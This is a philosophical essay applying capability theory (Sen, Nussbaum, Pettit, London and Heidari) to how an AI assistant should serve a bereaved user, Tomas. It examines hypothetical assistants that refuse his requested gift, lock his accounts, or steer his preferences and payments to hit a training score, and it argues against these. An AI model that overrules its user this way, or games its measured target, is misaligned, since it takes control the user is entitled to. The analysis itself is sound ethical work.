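Pettit agrees that the criticism would be damaging if accurate. He compares Cohen's athletic person to holidaymakers who get up early for hard walks and brisk swims and never lie in the sun. But Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended", and Pettit draws on Sen's earlier work on liberty to support him.

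That work began with a theorem Sen published in 1970 about rules for turning individual preferences into social decisions. He proved that no such rule can handle every combination of preferences, always follow a preference that everybody shares, and give at least two people the decisive say over something in their own personal sphere. Critics asked whether a "decisive say" meant that the person makes the choice or, more broadly, that what happens depends on what the person would have chosen. Sen defended the broader meaning with the case of an unconscious patient who is known to have opposed a certain treatment. The doctors think that withholding it will reduce the chances of recovery, but they respect the patient's wishes. Sen held that this serves the patient's liberty well, even though the patient does nothing.

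Pettit calls this decisive preference, as opposed to decisive choice. It requires more than satisfaction, because a preference can be satisfied by luck. The person must get the result because they prefer it. He describes several arrangements that would achieve this:

- The helper follows the person's current wishes or past instructions.
- The helper guesses what the person wants and expects to be dismissed for guessing wrongly.
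- The helper follows the wishes of somebody similar, and the person accepts this only because it gives them what they want.
- The helper works under some other constraint that has the same effect, and the person would change the arrangement if it stopped working.

An assistant could help Tomas in any of these ways while he was in the garden. If it pays the gas bill overnight because he asked it to pay the household bills, and would stop if he told it to, his preference is decisive even though he did not touch the account. His preference is merely satisfied if the assistant pays because it has calculated that he is better off with gas, and would carry on whatever he said. Designers can tell the two cases apart only by finding out what the assistant would do if Tomas wanted something else.

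The argument therefore has to drop the claim that only the person can take an option, since Tomas can have somebody take it for him. It should require instead that the outcome depend on his preference, whichever way that preference goes. The assistant may carry out the final step as long as Tomas makes the final decision. With this change, the capability target answers the charge that people are treated as passive. Unlike a bottle being filled at a dairy, Tomas has a say in what happens, even when he leaves all the work to others.

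People still receive some benefits that don't depend on their preferences. The bank may use a system that Tomas has never heard of to block a fraudulent payment. Pettit would call this good fortune rather than capability, but he doesn't think Sen has to ignore it, since giving people more capability normally improves their chances of good outcomes too.

Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, replies to Cohen by separating the question of what makes a person's life go well from the question of what just public policy should provide. Begon argues that policy should focus on freedom and control, which leaves room for lives to go well in ways that need no effort. Whether the reply extends to an AI assistant depends on whether the assistant is more like a public institution or a family member. Tomas's daughter can leave a meal without asking because she knows him, and he can tell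 her to stop. A company that runs the same software for millions of people knows each of them less well and has more power over them, so it seems closer to the institution. It has good reason to make control the main target, but no reason to withhold a fraud check until Tomas has learned to spot fraud.

### Losing a choice today to have more tomorrow

Suppose the gift to the hospice would use up a third of Tomas's savings. The assistant calculates that if he keeps the money, he will be able to retire early, replace the boiler or travel, and could still make the gift in five years. If he gives it away now, he will lose some of these options. An assistant that maximized his capabilities over the rest of his life could therefore refuse to make the transfer, this time on the grounds that it was protecting his freedom.

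The problem extends beyond generosity, because people also close off options when they marry, have children, buy a house or spend a summer on one thing instead of another. If the assistant counted only the range of lives still open to Tomas, it would have a reason to oppose almost every commitment he wanted to make, and he might end up with many opportunities without having used any of them.

Sen's notion of agency freedom, a person's real opportunity to pursue their own goals, is part of the answer. One of Sen's examples was someone who gives their life for a cause, and it would be absurd to discourage such a person on the grounds that death reduces their options. If the assistant gives weight to agency freedom, it must count Tomas's opportunity to make the gift now, for his own reasons. But it might still conclude that he will have more agency freedom overall if he waits.

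Sen's proposal about rights goes further. In what he called a goal-rights system, respecting rights is one of the goals by which we judge outcomes, and violating a right makes an outcome worse in itself. This is part of a wider view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls comprehensive consequentialism, that we should evaluate how a result comes about as well as the result. Women generally live longer than men, largely for biological reasons. If only an equal capability to live a long life mattered, health services ought to favour men. Sen objected that this would be unfair to women, and that the assessment should include the unfairness. In the same way, an assistant that refused to send the money would have to count its refusal as a wrong done to Tomas, in addition to any effect on his future.

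With a goal-rights system, the assistant would send the money in many more cases, but it would still be allowed to overrule Tomas once to prevent several worse violations later. If it predicts that having less money will force him to move in with relatives who will make all his decisions, one refusal today might prevent hundreds of intrusions. Sen allowed for the possibility that people should judge an outcome differently when they violate the right themselves, so the assistant's designers could give its own refusals extra weight. The more weight they add, the closer they come to a rule against refusing.

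Pettit's distinction between promoting and respecting a value explains why they might want such a rule. Promoting Tomas's control over his life means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting it means leaving his decisions to him, even when that will give him less control in the long run. The original argument concludes that the assistant *must* leave the decision to the person, so it needs a reason to respect the person's control. A target, in the sense of something to maximize, gives only a reason to promote, so replacing one target with another cannot provide the reason the argument needs.

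Utilitarians find this kind of respect puzzling. If Tomas's control over his life is so valuable, why not act so that he has more of it? The philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between respect and care offers an answer. Someone who cares about Tomas wants what is good for him, while someone who respects him recognises his authority to decide certain things and to object when others ignore his decisions. His daughter may think the gift is foolish and tell him so because she cares about him. But if she hides his chequebook, his complaint that the money was his still stands, even though she acted out of concern for him.

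On Darwall's view, authority is not another benefit that someone could provide more of later. This also explains why a capability target can go wrong in much the same way as a welfare target. Wanting someone to have a wide range of opportunities is a form of care, and it can coexist with overriding their choices, as when parents who want opportunities for their children make them go to school.

A utilitarian may answer that Darwall has assumed the authority he was supposed to justify. Pettit's account of freedom supplies an argument that assumes less. Pettit claims that a preference is not really decisive if it is decisive only by favour. He imagines somebody who can get whichever of A or B she prefers, but only as long as a powerful person stays well disposed towards her. She has to flatter him, stay out of his sight or hope that his mood doesn't change. If that counted as freedom, she could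 become free by learning not to mind the flattery, just as the prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

An assistant might let Tomas decide whenever it calculates that this is best. He can buy groceries and pay the plumber every time he wants to, but only because the assistant permits it, and if its forecast changes, it will block the payment. On Pettit's account, he was never free to spend his savings, even in the months when the assistant agreed with him. Designers who wanted to *promote* this kind of freedom would therefore have a reason to build an assistant that does not reserve the right to overrule him. Pettit adds that dependence on favour can be a matter of degree. Tomas depends less on the assistant if he can also make the transfer at a bank branch.

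Even if this argument is right, a large enough gain in later freedom could outweigh the loss and justify overruling him. But the loss is much larger than a single refused payment, because the standing power to refuse affects every decision he makes.

Robeyns cites a later distinction of Pettit's between option-freedom, which concerns the alternatives open to a person, and agency-freedom, which concerns the person's status among others. Pettit's agency-freedom is different from Sen's agency freedom. The traditional example of someone without it is a slave, who is subject to another's will however many alternatives the owner permits. Robeyns concludes that capabilities are a kind of option-freedom. If so, designers can greatly widen Tomas's options without changing his status. To answer the charge that they overrule people, they need both a capability target and a rule that the assistant respects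 his decisions about his own life. The charge still applies if they treat capability as one more quantity to maximize.

### Counting autonomy as part of welfare

A defender of the welfare target may wonder whether any of this requires capabilities. The designers could count autonomy, meaning living by one's own decisions, as part of what is good for Tomas, just as they could count running his own household.

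This proposal gives due weight to meals on the doorstep and blocked frauds. It explains why autonomy matters, and it lets the assistant treat a man who enjoys being in charge differently from one who would rather not think about money. It also avoids the puzzle about unused options, because they count only as far as having them makes the person's life better. In many ordinary cases, it would lead the assistant to act as it would if it aimed at capabilities.

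Sen's distinction between agency and well-being gives one reason to resist it. If people benefited every time they achieved a goal, it would be hard to say what they give up when they make sacrifices. Tomas may know that the gift will leave him worse off and want to make it anyway. The defender can reply that Tomas benefits from achieving an important goal but is still worse off overall. That reply accounts for the sacrifice, but it gives an assistant that maximizes his welfare a reason to prevent the gift.

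Giving autonomy a higher weight would not reliably solve this. Suppose that if the assistant refuses the gift, Tomas loses 10 units of autonomy now but gains 4 units of comfort and 12 units of autonomy later, because with more savings he will rely less on his daughter. Refusing comes out ahead by 6. If the designers double the weight on autonomy, the loss rises to 20 and the gains to 28, so refusing comes out ahead by 8, and the case for overruling him is stronger. A designer who maximized capabilities would face the same problem, so either target would need a separate rule to protect him.

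The two targets differ more clearly over freedoms that bring no benefit. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008) give the example of the right to vote. If we value what people can do, the right may still be good even if nobody votes and people would feel better if others decided for them. But if only well-being matters, it would be better to abolish the right if people's lives went better without it.

For Tomas, the equivalent is the power to take his accounts back. He may never use it and may find it a nagging worry. An assistant that counts autonomy only as part of his welfare could let this power lapse if the worry outweighed the benefit. An assistant that aims at capabilities would preserve it, which seems better, because otherwise he might change his mind too late to get the accounts back. The case is harder if he understands this and still asks to give up the power for good, because keeping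 it would then protect his options by ignoring his decision.

The targets also give the assistant different reasons to act once Tomas has a real choice. Under a welfare target, it still matters which option he takes. The designers can count pressure on him as a harm, but the assistant has a reason to nudge him whenever that would do more good than harm. Under a capability target with a rule of respect, the assistant should make sure that Tomas knows what the gift would cost him and that he is free to make it or not. After that, the designers have no reason to score the assistant higher if Tomas keeps the money.

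## Which capabilities count, and when outcomes should count instead

An assistant that leaves Tomas's decisions to him still has to decide what to help him with. If it spends an evening teaching him to read an investment statement, the bank's estate forms will have to wait, and he is grieving and has limited patience for both. It could also teach him to cook or play chess. No assistant can expand every capability, so someone must choose which ones to expand, and capability theorists have long disagreed about who that should be.

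### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum proposed one list for everybody. Her ten central capabilities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, are:

1. **Life:** living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** being well, with adequate food and shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having opportunities for sexual satisfaction.
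4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using the mind with the help of a decent education, making expressive works, and practising a religion.
5. **Emotions:** loving others, grieving for them, and being angry when anger is justified.
6. **Practical reason:** forming a view of the good life and reflecting on it critically.
7. **Affiliation:** living with others and caring about them, and having self-respect without suffering humiliation or discrimination.
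8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and the environment.
9. **Play:** laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, owning property, and seeking work on equal terms.

Tomas's trouble with money falls mostly under the tenth, though in his first months alone he might think the fifth more urgent.

Begon (2017) explains in *Capabilities for All?* that Nussbaum's grounds for the list have changed. She began by asking which things matter so much that we would not count a life without them as human. Later she offered the list as one that people of different religions and philosophies could accept for political purposes, without adopting it as a guide to life. According to the encyclopedia, she argues mainly by testing moral theories against our firmest intuitions, above all the idea of a dignified human life. For example,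 we are sure that rape damages a person's dignity, and she thinks the capability approach captures this better than its rivals. She gives a smaller role to what people would want if their desires were informed, because many people's actual desires are uninformed.

The items are specific enough to show where people are deprived, but deliberately broad enough to let each person decide whether and how to use the opportunity. They also state only a minimum. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) declined to offer a complete assessment of anyone's quality of life, because a just government should not rely on a complete theory of what is valuable.

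Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argued that capabilities can support a theory of justice only if we specify which ones are most important to protect. Otherwise a government could cite whatever freedoms it happened to provide as sufficient. Peter Levine's blog post *introducing the Capabilities Approach* adds that a stated list lets critics object to one item or propose another, and give their reasons.

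Sen has always refused to commit to such a list. Robeyns explains that he had two reasons. The right selection depends on its purpose, so a list that suits a study of poverty may not suit a theory of justice. He also thinks that theory alone cannot settle the matter, and that the people a policy will affect should decide which capabilities count, through public discussion and democratic procedures.

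Robeyns thinks the two sides were partly arguing about different things. The capability approach in general needs no list, because people use it for so many purposes, but each particular use needs some selection. On her reading, Sen accepts this and objects only to using the same list everywhere. He would also take procedures for choosing more seriously than Nussbaum does. An AI assistant is a particular use of the approach, so its designers cannot leave the selection open as Sen does, but they can follow him on who should make it.

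### A developer's list or the user's life plan

Following Nussbaum, the company that develops the assistant could publish a list of capabilities, which users and regulators could then dispute item by item. Every user would be owed the same minimum, even if they were too timid to ask for it.

But a list that suits everybody is little help in deciding what to do on a particular evening. "Control over one's environment" covers both the investment statement and the estate forms, but doesn't determine which should come first. The developer also lacks the standing of a legislature. Nussbaum wanted governments to guarantee her list, and citizens can vote out a government that interprets it badly, but if the developer does so, Tomas can only cancel his subscription.

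Sen's second reason supports letting the user set the priorities instead, because a policy on how to help one man with his household affects him most. The assistant could take its priorities from Tomas's life plan. If he wants to stay in the house, keep up the garden and make the gift to the hospice, the estate forms come first, because he cannot make the gift until the bank releases the money.

This is a better guide when the user has a plan. A few months after the funeral, Tomas may want nothing except to get through the week. Sen's citizens also discuss their priorities with people who can disagree with them, while Tomas may be discussing his only with the assistant. And some plans are bad for other people. Begon discusses an example by Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell, a "Humourless Warrior" who has no use for jokes and is inclined to use force. The warrior would like help with his capability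 for aggression. A developer can leave that capability off its list, but an assistant that took all its aims from its user would need another reason to refuse.

The developer could combine the two options by guaranteeing every user a few capabilities, such as being able to see the accounts, stop a payment and take back control, and using the user's life plan to choose everything beyond that. This resembles Nussbaum's approach, which sets a fixed threshold and leaves people free above it. It also avoids counting all possible goals equally, as some measures of empowerment in machine learning nearly do.

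### Whether the approach is itself paternalist

Nussbaum is willing to intervene in some cases where people do not want a guaranteed minimum. Begon collects passages in which Nussbaum says that health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason may be important enough for governments to promote the functioning itself, for example through safety rules and laws against drug use. Nussbaum also thinks interference is often justified when adults want to give up a major capability permanently, as in voluntary slavery. In Tomas's case, this could mean refusing to let him sign away the power to take back his accounts.

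Designers could drop these exceptions, but the capability approach may itself be paternalist. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Ian Carter (2014) compared three accounts of how the value of capabilities relates to the value of functionings and found some degree of paternalism in each. The least paternalist account holds that people should be free to decide whether to use their capabilities, but that it still matters that they have certain specific ones. To identify these, Carter writes in a passage quoted by Begon, "we shall still need to refer to a list of independently specified functionings".

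Valuing the freedom to do specific things already involves valuing those things. Suppose the designers have the assistant teach Tomas budgeting rather than chess, but don't insist that he ever draw up a budget. To explain why the freedom to budget matters more than the freedom to play chess, they would still have to say that running a household matters more in a life than playing chess.

Capability theorists could avoid this by valuing freedom regardless of what it is freedom to do. Carter thinks they hesitate because they also want to avoid fetishism, here the mistake of valuing opportunities without regard to what people can achieve with them. He recommends adding what he calls the non-specific value of freedom, and argues that only an account that includes it would avoid paternalism entirely.

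This is partly right, because Tomas does not know what he will want at 70, so easily accessible money has value beyond any use he can now name. But non-specific value does little to help choose what to teach him, because learning chess openings has it too. It is more useful as a reason to leave some room for goals he has not yet thought of than as a replacement for his plan.

Carter's charge, applied to an assistant, also seems to be one of perfectionism rather than paternalism. Begon distinguishes the two, defining perfectionism as the view that some ways of living are better than others and that institutions may act on this. Choosing capabilities by the worth of the corresponding functionings is perfectionist, but it becomes paternalist only if the assistant starts pressing people or withholding things from them. An assistant that offers budgeting lessons to a man who can decline them does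 neither. Perfectionism is a smaller fault, though a developer's opinions about how to live still matter when the same software makes the same suggestions to millions of people.

If Tomas chooses budgeting himself, the designers don't have to think it ranks above chess, only that his reasons count. This reply depends on Sen's idea of leaving the selection to the people concerned, but critics have argued that the charge applies to Sen too. Séverine Deneulin's *Perfectionism, Paternalism and Liberalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* (2002) discusses both authors, and Begon counts it among the works that accuse Nussbaum of imposing her own idea of flourishing. *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson 2016) argues that Sen's procedure has people decide what matters by reflecting on it together, but assumes that such reflection is valuable without having them decide that in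 the same way.

An assistant that asks Tomas to set out his life plan makes a similar assumption. He may never have had a plan and may like it that way. Designers can allow for this by treating "I take things as they come" as a complete answer. They will still be assuming that his own decisions matter. Jansson's argument seems right on this point but not very damaging, because an assistant that respected people without assuming this would have to respect something other than their decisions.

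Begon's own objection is that Nussbaum's list does not fit everyone. It includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, but an asexual person may be unable to achieve such satisfaction and may not miss it. Some autistic people are in a similar position with parts of affiliation, such as imagining another person's situation. Offering them a cure on the grounds that nobody can live a dignified life without that functioning would still insult them, even if they were free to refuse it. Begon proposes defining capabilities as opportunities to control certain central areas of life, whatever a person then does in them.

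Begon's approach would improve a developer's list of capabilities. Suppose the list includes "being able to invest savings for a return", and a user's religion forbids interest. If the list instead named control over one's money, the assistant would help him find an account that pays no interest. Someone must still judge which areas are central, but people who disagree about how to use money can agree that control over it matters.

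Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, doubted whether promoting functionings would stay the exception. Starting from Nussbaum's own statements, he identified five kinds of case in which a capability theory can hardly avoid it, and argued that some of them tend to expand. This could happen with an assistant. Tomas must be able to concentrate to take back his accounts, and he must sleep to concentrate, but he sleeps badly when he drinks. An assistant responsible for his capability to manage his accounts could therefore end up monitoring how much wine he drinks.

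Claassen argues that how far this tendency goes depends on how high the thresholds are, how many capabilities are on the list, and how the theory treats people who lose capabilities through their own choices. Designers who take the warning seriously would therefore guarantee few capabilities, set the thresholds low, and hold Tomas responsible for how he spends his evenings. But lists tend to grow, and Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* observes that it is not obvious where to stop once you have started naming capabilities. Claassen later responded by organising the theory around a single central capability, "navigational agency", which is roughly the ability to find one's own way among the options a society offers.

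### Preferences that shrink to fit

Relying on the user's life plan has a weakness that a fixed list does not, because people may cut their plans down to what they think they can have. Philosophers speak of adaptive preferences when someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach. Nussbaum was concerned with women who had adjusted to second-class status. If we ask only whether they have what they want, we may find nothing wrong.

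A list is partly a defence against this, since it counts illiteracy as a deprivation even when the person says she doesn't mind. Nussbaum trusts the list over such a report because, as she argues in a passage quoted by Begon, preferences for the central capabilities tend to change in one direction, like preferences people form by learning. Someone who doesn't mind being illiterate may well change her mind once she can read, but she will not usually wish to be illiterate again. Nussbaum (2014) added that having capabilities helps to prevent pessimistic preferences from forming, because it gives people grounds for hope.

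Tomas says that he was never any good with money. His wife did the accounts for decades, so we can't tell from his words alone whether this is an adaptive preference or a fair report by a man who would rather be in the garden.

An assistant can make the question harder to answer without trying to persuade Tomas of anything. It infers what he wants from what he asks for and accepts. He seems to dislike dealing with bills, so it handles them. After six months the accounts are less familiar to him, so looking at them takes more effort and worries him more. He asks fewer questions and accepts more suggestions, which the assistant takes as further evidence that he wants to be left out. Its estimate of his preferences becomes more accurate partly because its own actions have changed them.

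An investigator can establish that women have never been to school, whatever the women say about it. Tomas still has every option, but how difficult each one looks to him has changed. The obvious evidence, his messages and choices, comes from the same months in which the assistant was influencing him. Comparing him with his earlier self is also inconclusive, because he was newly bereaved then. A developer could compare many users under different settings, but it would learn only about the average user and would have to alter people's preferences to study them.

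Nussbaum's point about learning suggests a more practical check. The assistant could keep a record of what Tomas said he wanted at the start, remind him of it, and offer him a month of running the accounts with as much help as he liked. If he still preferred to delegate after that, his preference would at least be informed by experience of the alternative. If he turned down the month, the assistant should accept that. Suspecting that his preference is adaptive is a good reason to offer him a chance to test it but a poor reason to overrule him, especially since people also change their minds for good reasons. Begon's examples show the risk of overruling him, since many asexual and autistic people have had to listen to others explain that they only think they are content.

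### Where functionings are the better target

Robeyns describes the argument for capabilities over functionings as mainly an argument against paternalism. It assumes that the person can choose. Robeyns reports that all capability theorists agree to look at functionings when the person cannot, as with infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. We want a baby to be nourished, and it would make no sense to ask only whether she had the opportunity to be.

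Older children are a mixed case. Suppose Tomas's nine-year-old granddaughter uses the same assistant for her homework. If it only made sure that she *could* learn fractions whenever she chose, it would fail her, because her capabilities at 20 depend on what she actually learns now. By 16 she will have views about what to study, and the assistant should give those more weight than it gives her views now about whether to learn fractions.

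Adults can also lose the ability to decide. Suppose that at 80 Tomas has dementia and no longer understands what a standing order is. The assistant's work should then be judged by whether his house is warm and his bills are paid. Robeyns suggests making up for lost agency either by having a steward choose for the person or by guiding the person through the choice. Guidance should come first where it is still possible. Tomas may be unable to compare investments but still know that he wants to stay in his own home. His earlier wishes can also guide the steward, just as an unconscious patient's earlier wishes guide the doctors in Sen's example.

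A doctor, a court or someone Tomas appointed while he was well should decide whether he has reached this point, not the assistant. If the assistant could declare its user incapable whenever he refused good advice, it could get around every refusal.

Robeyns notes that the same argument could extend to everyone, since ordinary adults act on impulse and habit and make systematic mistakes. In her view, a capability theory may consistently either protect people from these mistakes or leave them free to make them. For an assistant, leaving people free is the safer general rule. If Tomas forgets a bill, for example, he needs only a reminder. Nearly every decision involves some habit, so if habit counted as a partial loss of capacity, the exception would cover nearly every decision.

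Some abilities survive only with use. A person who never speaks his second language will eventually lose it, and Tomas may likewise lose the ability to take back his accounts if he never looks at them. The aim of preserving capabilities therefore gives the assistant a reason to encourage a functioning. How quickly such skills fade is an empirical question, but the assistant might suggest that Tomas pay the bills himself one month in every six. Because the purpose is to protect an option of his, he should be free to tell the assistant that he no longer cares about keeping it.

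With errands, the user wants only the result. Suppose Tomas needs a new lid for his compost bin. He could find one himself and doesn't want to get better at it, so an assistant that turned the purchase into a lesson in comparing retailers would be tiresome and slightly insulting. It should order the right lid at a fair price. This fits a capability target better than it may seem to, because Tomas chose to delegate and can cancel the order, and no capability he cares about depends on doing the task himself. Most requests to assistants are probably closer to this errand than to the estate example.

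Other people's capabilities can also depend on what someone does. In Robeyns's example, protecting a child against measles requires enough other people to be vaccinated, not just able to get vaccinated. Similarly, if Tomas and his daughter share an account for the upkeep of the house, she can rely on it only if he pays in. The assistant then has a reason to care whether Tomas pays, as well as whether he can, but that reason is his daughter's interest rather than his own good.

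### Secure functionings

Wolff and de-Shalit argue that it matters whether a disadvantaged person's functionings are secure, which suggests a target somewhere between functionings and capabilities. Consider two widowers whose bills were all paid last year. One has a month's income in reserve and a daughter who knows where the papers are. The other depends on a single password that he has not written down. A functioning target based only on last year's payments would rate the two men equally, but on Wolff and de-Shalit's view the second is worse off because his functioning is less secure.

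For many users, aiming at secure functionings would remove much of what is wrong with a functioning target. The assistant would have to consider what would happen to Tomas's household if the company withdrew the product or he went into hospital. It would have a reason to put the papers in order and show his daughter where they are, even if he took no interest in them.

Security is still different from capability. A prisoner's meals may be very secure. If Tomas's assistant locked his accounts and paid every bill from a reserve he could not touch, their payment would be about as secure as possible, but he would have no control over it. Someone close to losing his home may reasonably care more about security than control. Tomas is comfortable, so he has less to gain from extra security and more to lose from the locked accounts.

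### What designers can observe

The most practical reason for preferring functionings is that they are easier to observe, since a paid bill leaves a record but an unused option doesn't. Robeyns reports that many researchers use functionings as a proxy for capabilities. This method works best for groups. If one group does worse than another, researchers infer that its members had fewer real opportunities, unless they had a plausible reason to choose differently.

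A developer could reason the same way. If recently bereaved users hardly ever take back a task they have delegated, while other users often do, the developer should suspect that something is making this difficult for the bereaved users. But they may also have more reason to want a rest. The developer also could not tell from this comparison whether Tomas in particular could take back his accounts tomorrow.

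How much an outcome reveals about people's capabilities also depends on the kind of outcome. Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt, whom Robeyns quotes, point out that nobody chooses some outcomes, such as being assaulted, so we can attribute the whole difference between people in those outcomes to their capabilities. Nobody chooses to lose money to fraud either, so a developer can use fraud losses as direct evidence. Preferences may affect other outcomes, but it may be reasonable in public policy to assume that they do not. Late fees are plausibly an example, since few people pay them on purpose. In the remaining cases, only further evidence will show whether a difference reflects capability. If Tomas has not opened a bank statement since March, he may be unable to understand it or may prefer to spend his time on other things.

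The natural way to get that evidence is to ask Tomas to try. He could make one payment himself, or explain to his daughter what leaves the account each month. A few such trials would show more about his capability than a year of paid bills. The trials become less informative if the designers train the assistant on the results. An assistant that scores higher whenever Tomas makes a payment himself will learn to get him to make payments, even on evenings when he would rather be in the garden. The designers will then have turned their test of a capability into a target for a functioning. They can prevent this by running the trials rarely, with his agreement, and keeping the results out of the training score, but they will then need something else to train on.

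## A formal model of benefit and assistance

To judge an assistant by its effect on Tomas's capabilities, designers need to know exactly when a change in his options is an improvement. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) proposes a mathematical definition. London, a philosopher, and Heidari, a computer scientist, wanted terms that ethicists and engineers could share. They also thought AI ethics had neglected benefit, since roughly half of its published frameworks do not mention it.

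The model describes one person and the lives open to them. This person could be someone other than the AI system's user, such as an older woman whose children have put a monitoring device in her home.

### From resources to reachable lives

London and Heidari start from notation that Sen used and divide a person's situation into four parts:

- **Resources (x):** the money, possessions and services the person can get hold of, including information and the AI system itself.
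- **Personal characteristics (c):** physical abilities and acquired skills, which correspond to Nussbaum's basic and internal capabilities.
- **Social conditions (s):** infrastructure, such as libraries and buses, and social norms. London and Heidari added this part to Sen's notation.
- **Pattern of use (f):** what the person does with the resources.

Together these determine a life, which the model represents as a list of functionings, b:

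b = f(x; s, c)

For example, an older woman can read the books she likes if there is a library and no custom keeps her at home (s), she has the means to travel to the library (x), she can see and knows the language (c), and she goes and borrows something (f). Her capability set, Q, is the set of lives that result from combining every set of resources she could obtain with every way she could use it.

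When he makes a choice, Tomas can decide what to buy and do, but not how experienced he is with money or how patient his bank is. He can change some of this over time, because practice builds skills. An assistant can therefore add to his resources by getting the bank to release his savings, improve his characteristics by teaching him to budget, or try to change the conditions around him, perhaps by finding a branch that deals with bereaved customers. London and Heidari say that choosing between these is always an ethical question, which the model does not resolve.

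To work out Q, an assistant would have to know c and s, which users rarely describe. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can infer them. They wrote 400 requests for help from people who face severe limits on their options but don't mention them, such as an Afghan girl who watches her twin brother leave for school. They put the requests to 15 models and had one of the 15, Gemini 3.5 Flash, score every answer from 1 to 5. All 15 models scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for giving advice the person could act on, by 0.81 points on average. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for advice.

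The two scores use different criteria, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, and the situations are much harsher than Tomas's. But the result fits the model, because c and s are only inputs, and working out which lives they allow is a further step. An assistant could notice that Tomas is newly bereaved and still advise him to pay a bill from an account the bank has frozen.

### Decent lives and best lives

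London and Heidari pick out two parts of Q, one based on what everybody is entitled to and one based on what the particular person values, rather than measuring that person's freedom by the size of Q.

Q* contains the lives in Q that reach a minimum level of every fundamental capability. London and Heidari take these capabilities from Nussbaum's list and let the thresholds vary with c because some people with profound disabilities could never reach the usual level. Everyone is entitled to have at least one life in Q*, whatever they want, because people need these capabilities to form, follow and revise a life plan.

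M depends on the person's own life plan. A function, v, rates each life separately on each of the person's values. Sen's version gave each life a single number. London and Heidari use several because a single number would require every part of a life to fit on one scale, and some people refuse on principle to measure certain parts of their lives against others. One life beats another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. M contains every life in Q that no other life in Q beats.

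Suppose Tomas's life plan comes down to two values, financial security and family, and he rates each from 0 to 5. London and Heidari use a similar pair of ratings as an illustration, and warn that they don't recommend such a crude summary of anyone's life plan. Tomas can reach three lives:

| Life | Security | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Keep his full-time job and his house | 3 | 1 |
| Retire now and move near his daughter | 1 | 3 |
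| Retire now and stay where he is | 1 | 1 |

Retiring and staying put, (1,1), is not in M, because keeping the job gives him more security and no less family. Keeping the job, (3,1), and moving, (1,3), are both in M, since keeping the job gives him more security and moving gives him more family. The model does not determine which he should choose.

The ratings in v reflect what Tomas would say if he were well informed and had thought about it. London and Heidari use another function, u, for any other preferences he might act on, such as a sudden desire. Choosing a pencil by u is harmless, but if he makes a momentous choice by u when it conflicts with v, they call it a breakdown in his agency.

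M usually lies inside Q*, because most people's plans require things like good health and safety. But a person may prefer a life below one of the thresholds. Tomas might want to give the hospice so much that he could no longer heat the house properly. He could still have a decent life by keeping the money, so nobody would have denied him what he is entitled to. London and Heidari treat his case very differently from that of someone who lives in a cold house because they have no alternative.

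### What a helper must not take away

An interaction, in the model, is anything another person or an AI system does that changes the resources, characteristics or social conditions of the person concerned. London and Heidari give two conditions that it must meet to be morally permissible:

- **Threshold condition:** if Q* contained at least one life before the interaction, it must contain at least one afterwards.
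- **Replacement condition:** for every life that was in M, the person must afterwards be able to reach a life that is at least as good on every one of their values.

The threshold condition is weak, since an assistant could reduce the number of decent lives open to a person from a hundred to one without violating it. London and Heidari accept this because Q* represents a minimum, not how well someone's life is going. The replacement condition matters more for a man like Tomas, who is in little danger of falling below a threshold.

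Suppose the assistant hands in Tomas's notice at work and uses his final pay to get a flat across the street from his daughter. He loses a life rated (3,1) and gains one rated (1,5). The total rating of his best option rises from 4 to 6, but the highest security rating he can reach falls from 3 to 1. The assistant has therefore broken the replacement condition, regardless of how much Tomas gains in family life.

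*A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) would allow the opposite verdict. It treats capabilities as ways of moving from one state of the world to another. Each state has a single value for each person, and a person's capability value is the highest value they can reach. If a state's value is the sum of Tomas's ratings, the flat is a gain of 2. Parikh wanted a number because a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line has to compare what each would do for different people. London and Heidari's model doesn't allow that comparison. An assistant that serves one man seldom needs to make it, and avoids a serious mistake by not treating security and family as the same kind of thing.

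The replacement condition also protects the gift to the hospice. If supporting the hospice is one of Tomas's values, an assistant that made the gift impossible could not compensate for that with early retirement and a trip to Norway. Sen's partial ranking suggested the same result, and the replacement condition makes it a rule about what a helper may do. The rule is strict, because even a slight loss of security would violate it if no other option open to Tomas offered as much security.

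### Weak benefit and assistance

Almost any new product lets somebody do something they could not do before. London and Heidari call the new ability a weak benefit if it improves a person's options only according to u. Their example is a voice-controlled speaker that lets its owner play music without finding a phone. Some people enjoy that, but for many it does nothing to advance their life plans. In an article from their university, Carnegie Mellon, London asked how many people had bought an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and no longer used it.

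A benefit is meaningful if it improves Q* or M, and London and Heidari reserve the word "assistance" for meaningful benefits. Software that locates people in collapsed buildings after an earthquake assists them by protecting their most basic capabilities. A meal planner may assist an older man in the early stages of cognitive decline. He can still feed himself but is losing the ability to cook for friends, which he cares about more.

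Suppose the assistant discovers that Tomas's employer would let him work his usual hours over four days for the same pay, so he could visit his daughter on long weekends. This adds a life rated (3,2). That life beats (3,1), and he can still move if he prefers, so the assistant has assisted him. If the assistant instead finds him a cheap caravan on the coast, further from his daughter, it adds a life rated (1,0). All three of his original options beat this one, so M stays the same. The caravan is at most a weak benefit, if it appeals to him after a sunny weekend.

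London and Heidari explain in words that an interaction assists someone if it adds a new way of carrying out their life plan without taking others away. A part-time job rated (2,2) does this, but it doesn't satisfy their formula, which requires some life to beat one that was already in M, because (2,2) beats neither (3,1) nor (1,3). The explanation in words seems right, since a man torn between two values may be looking for exactly this kind of compromise.

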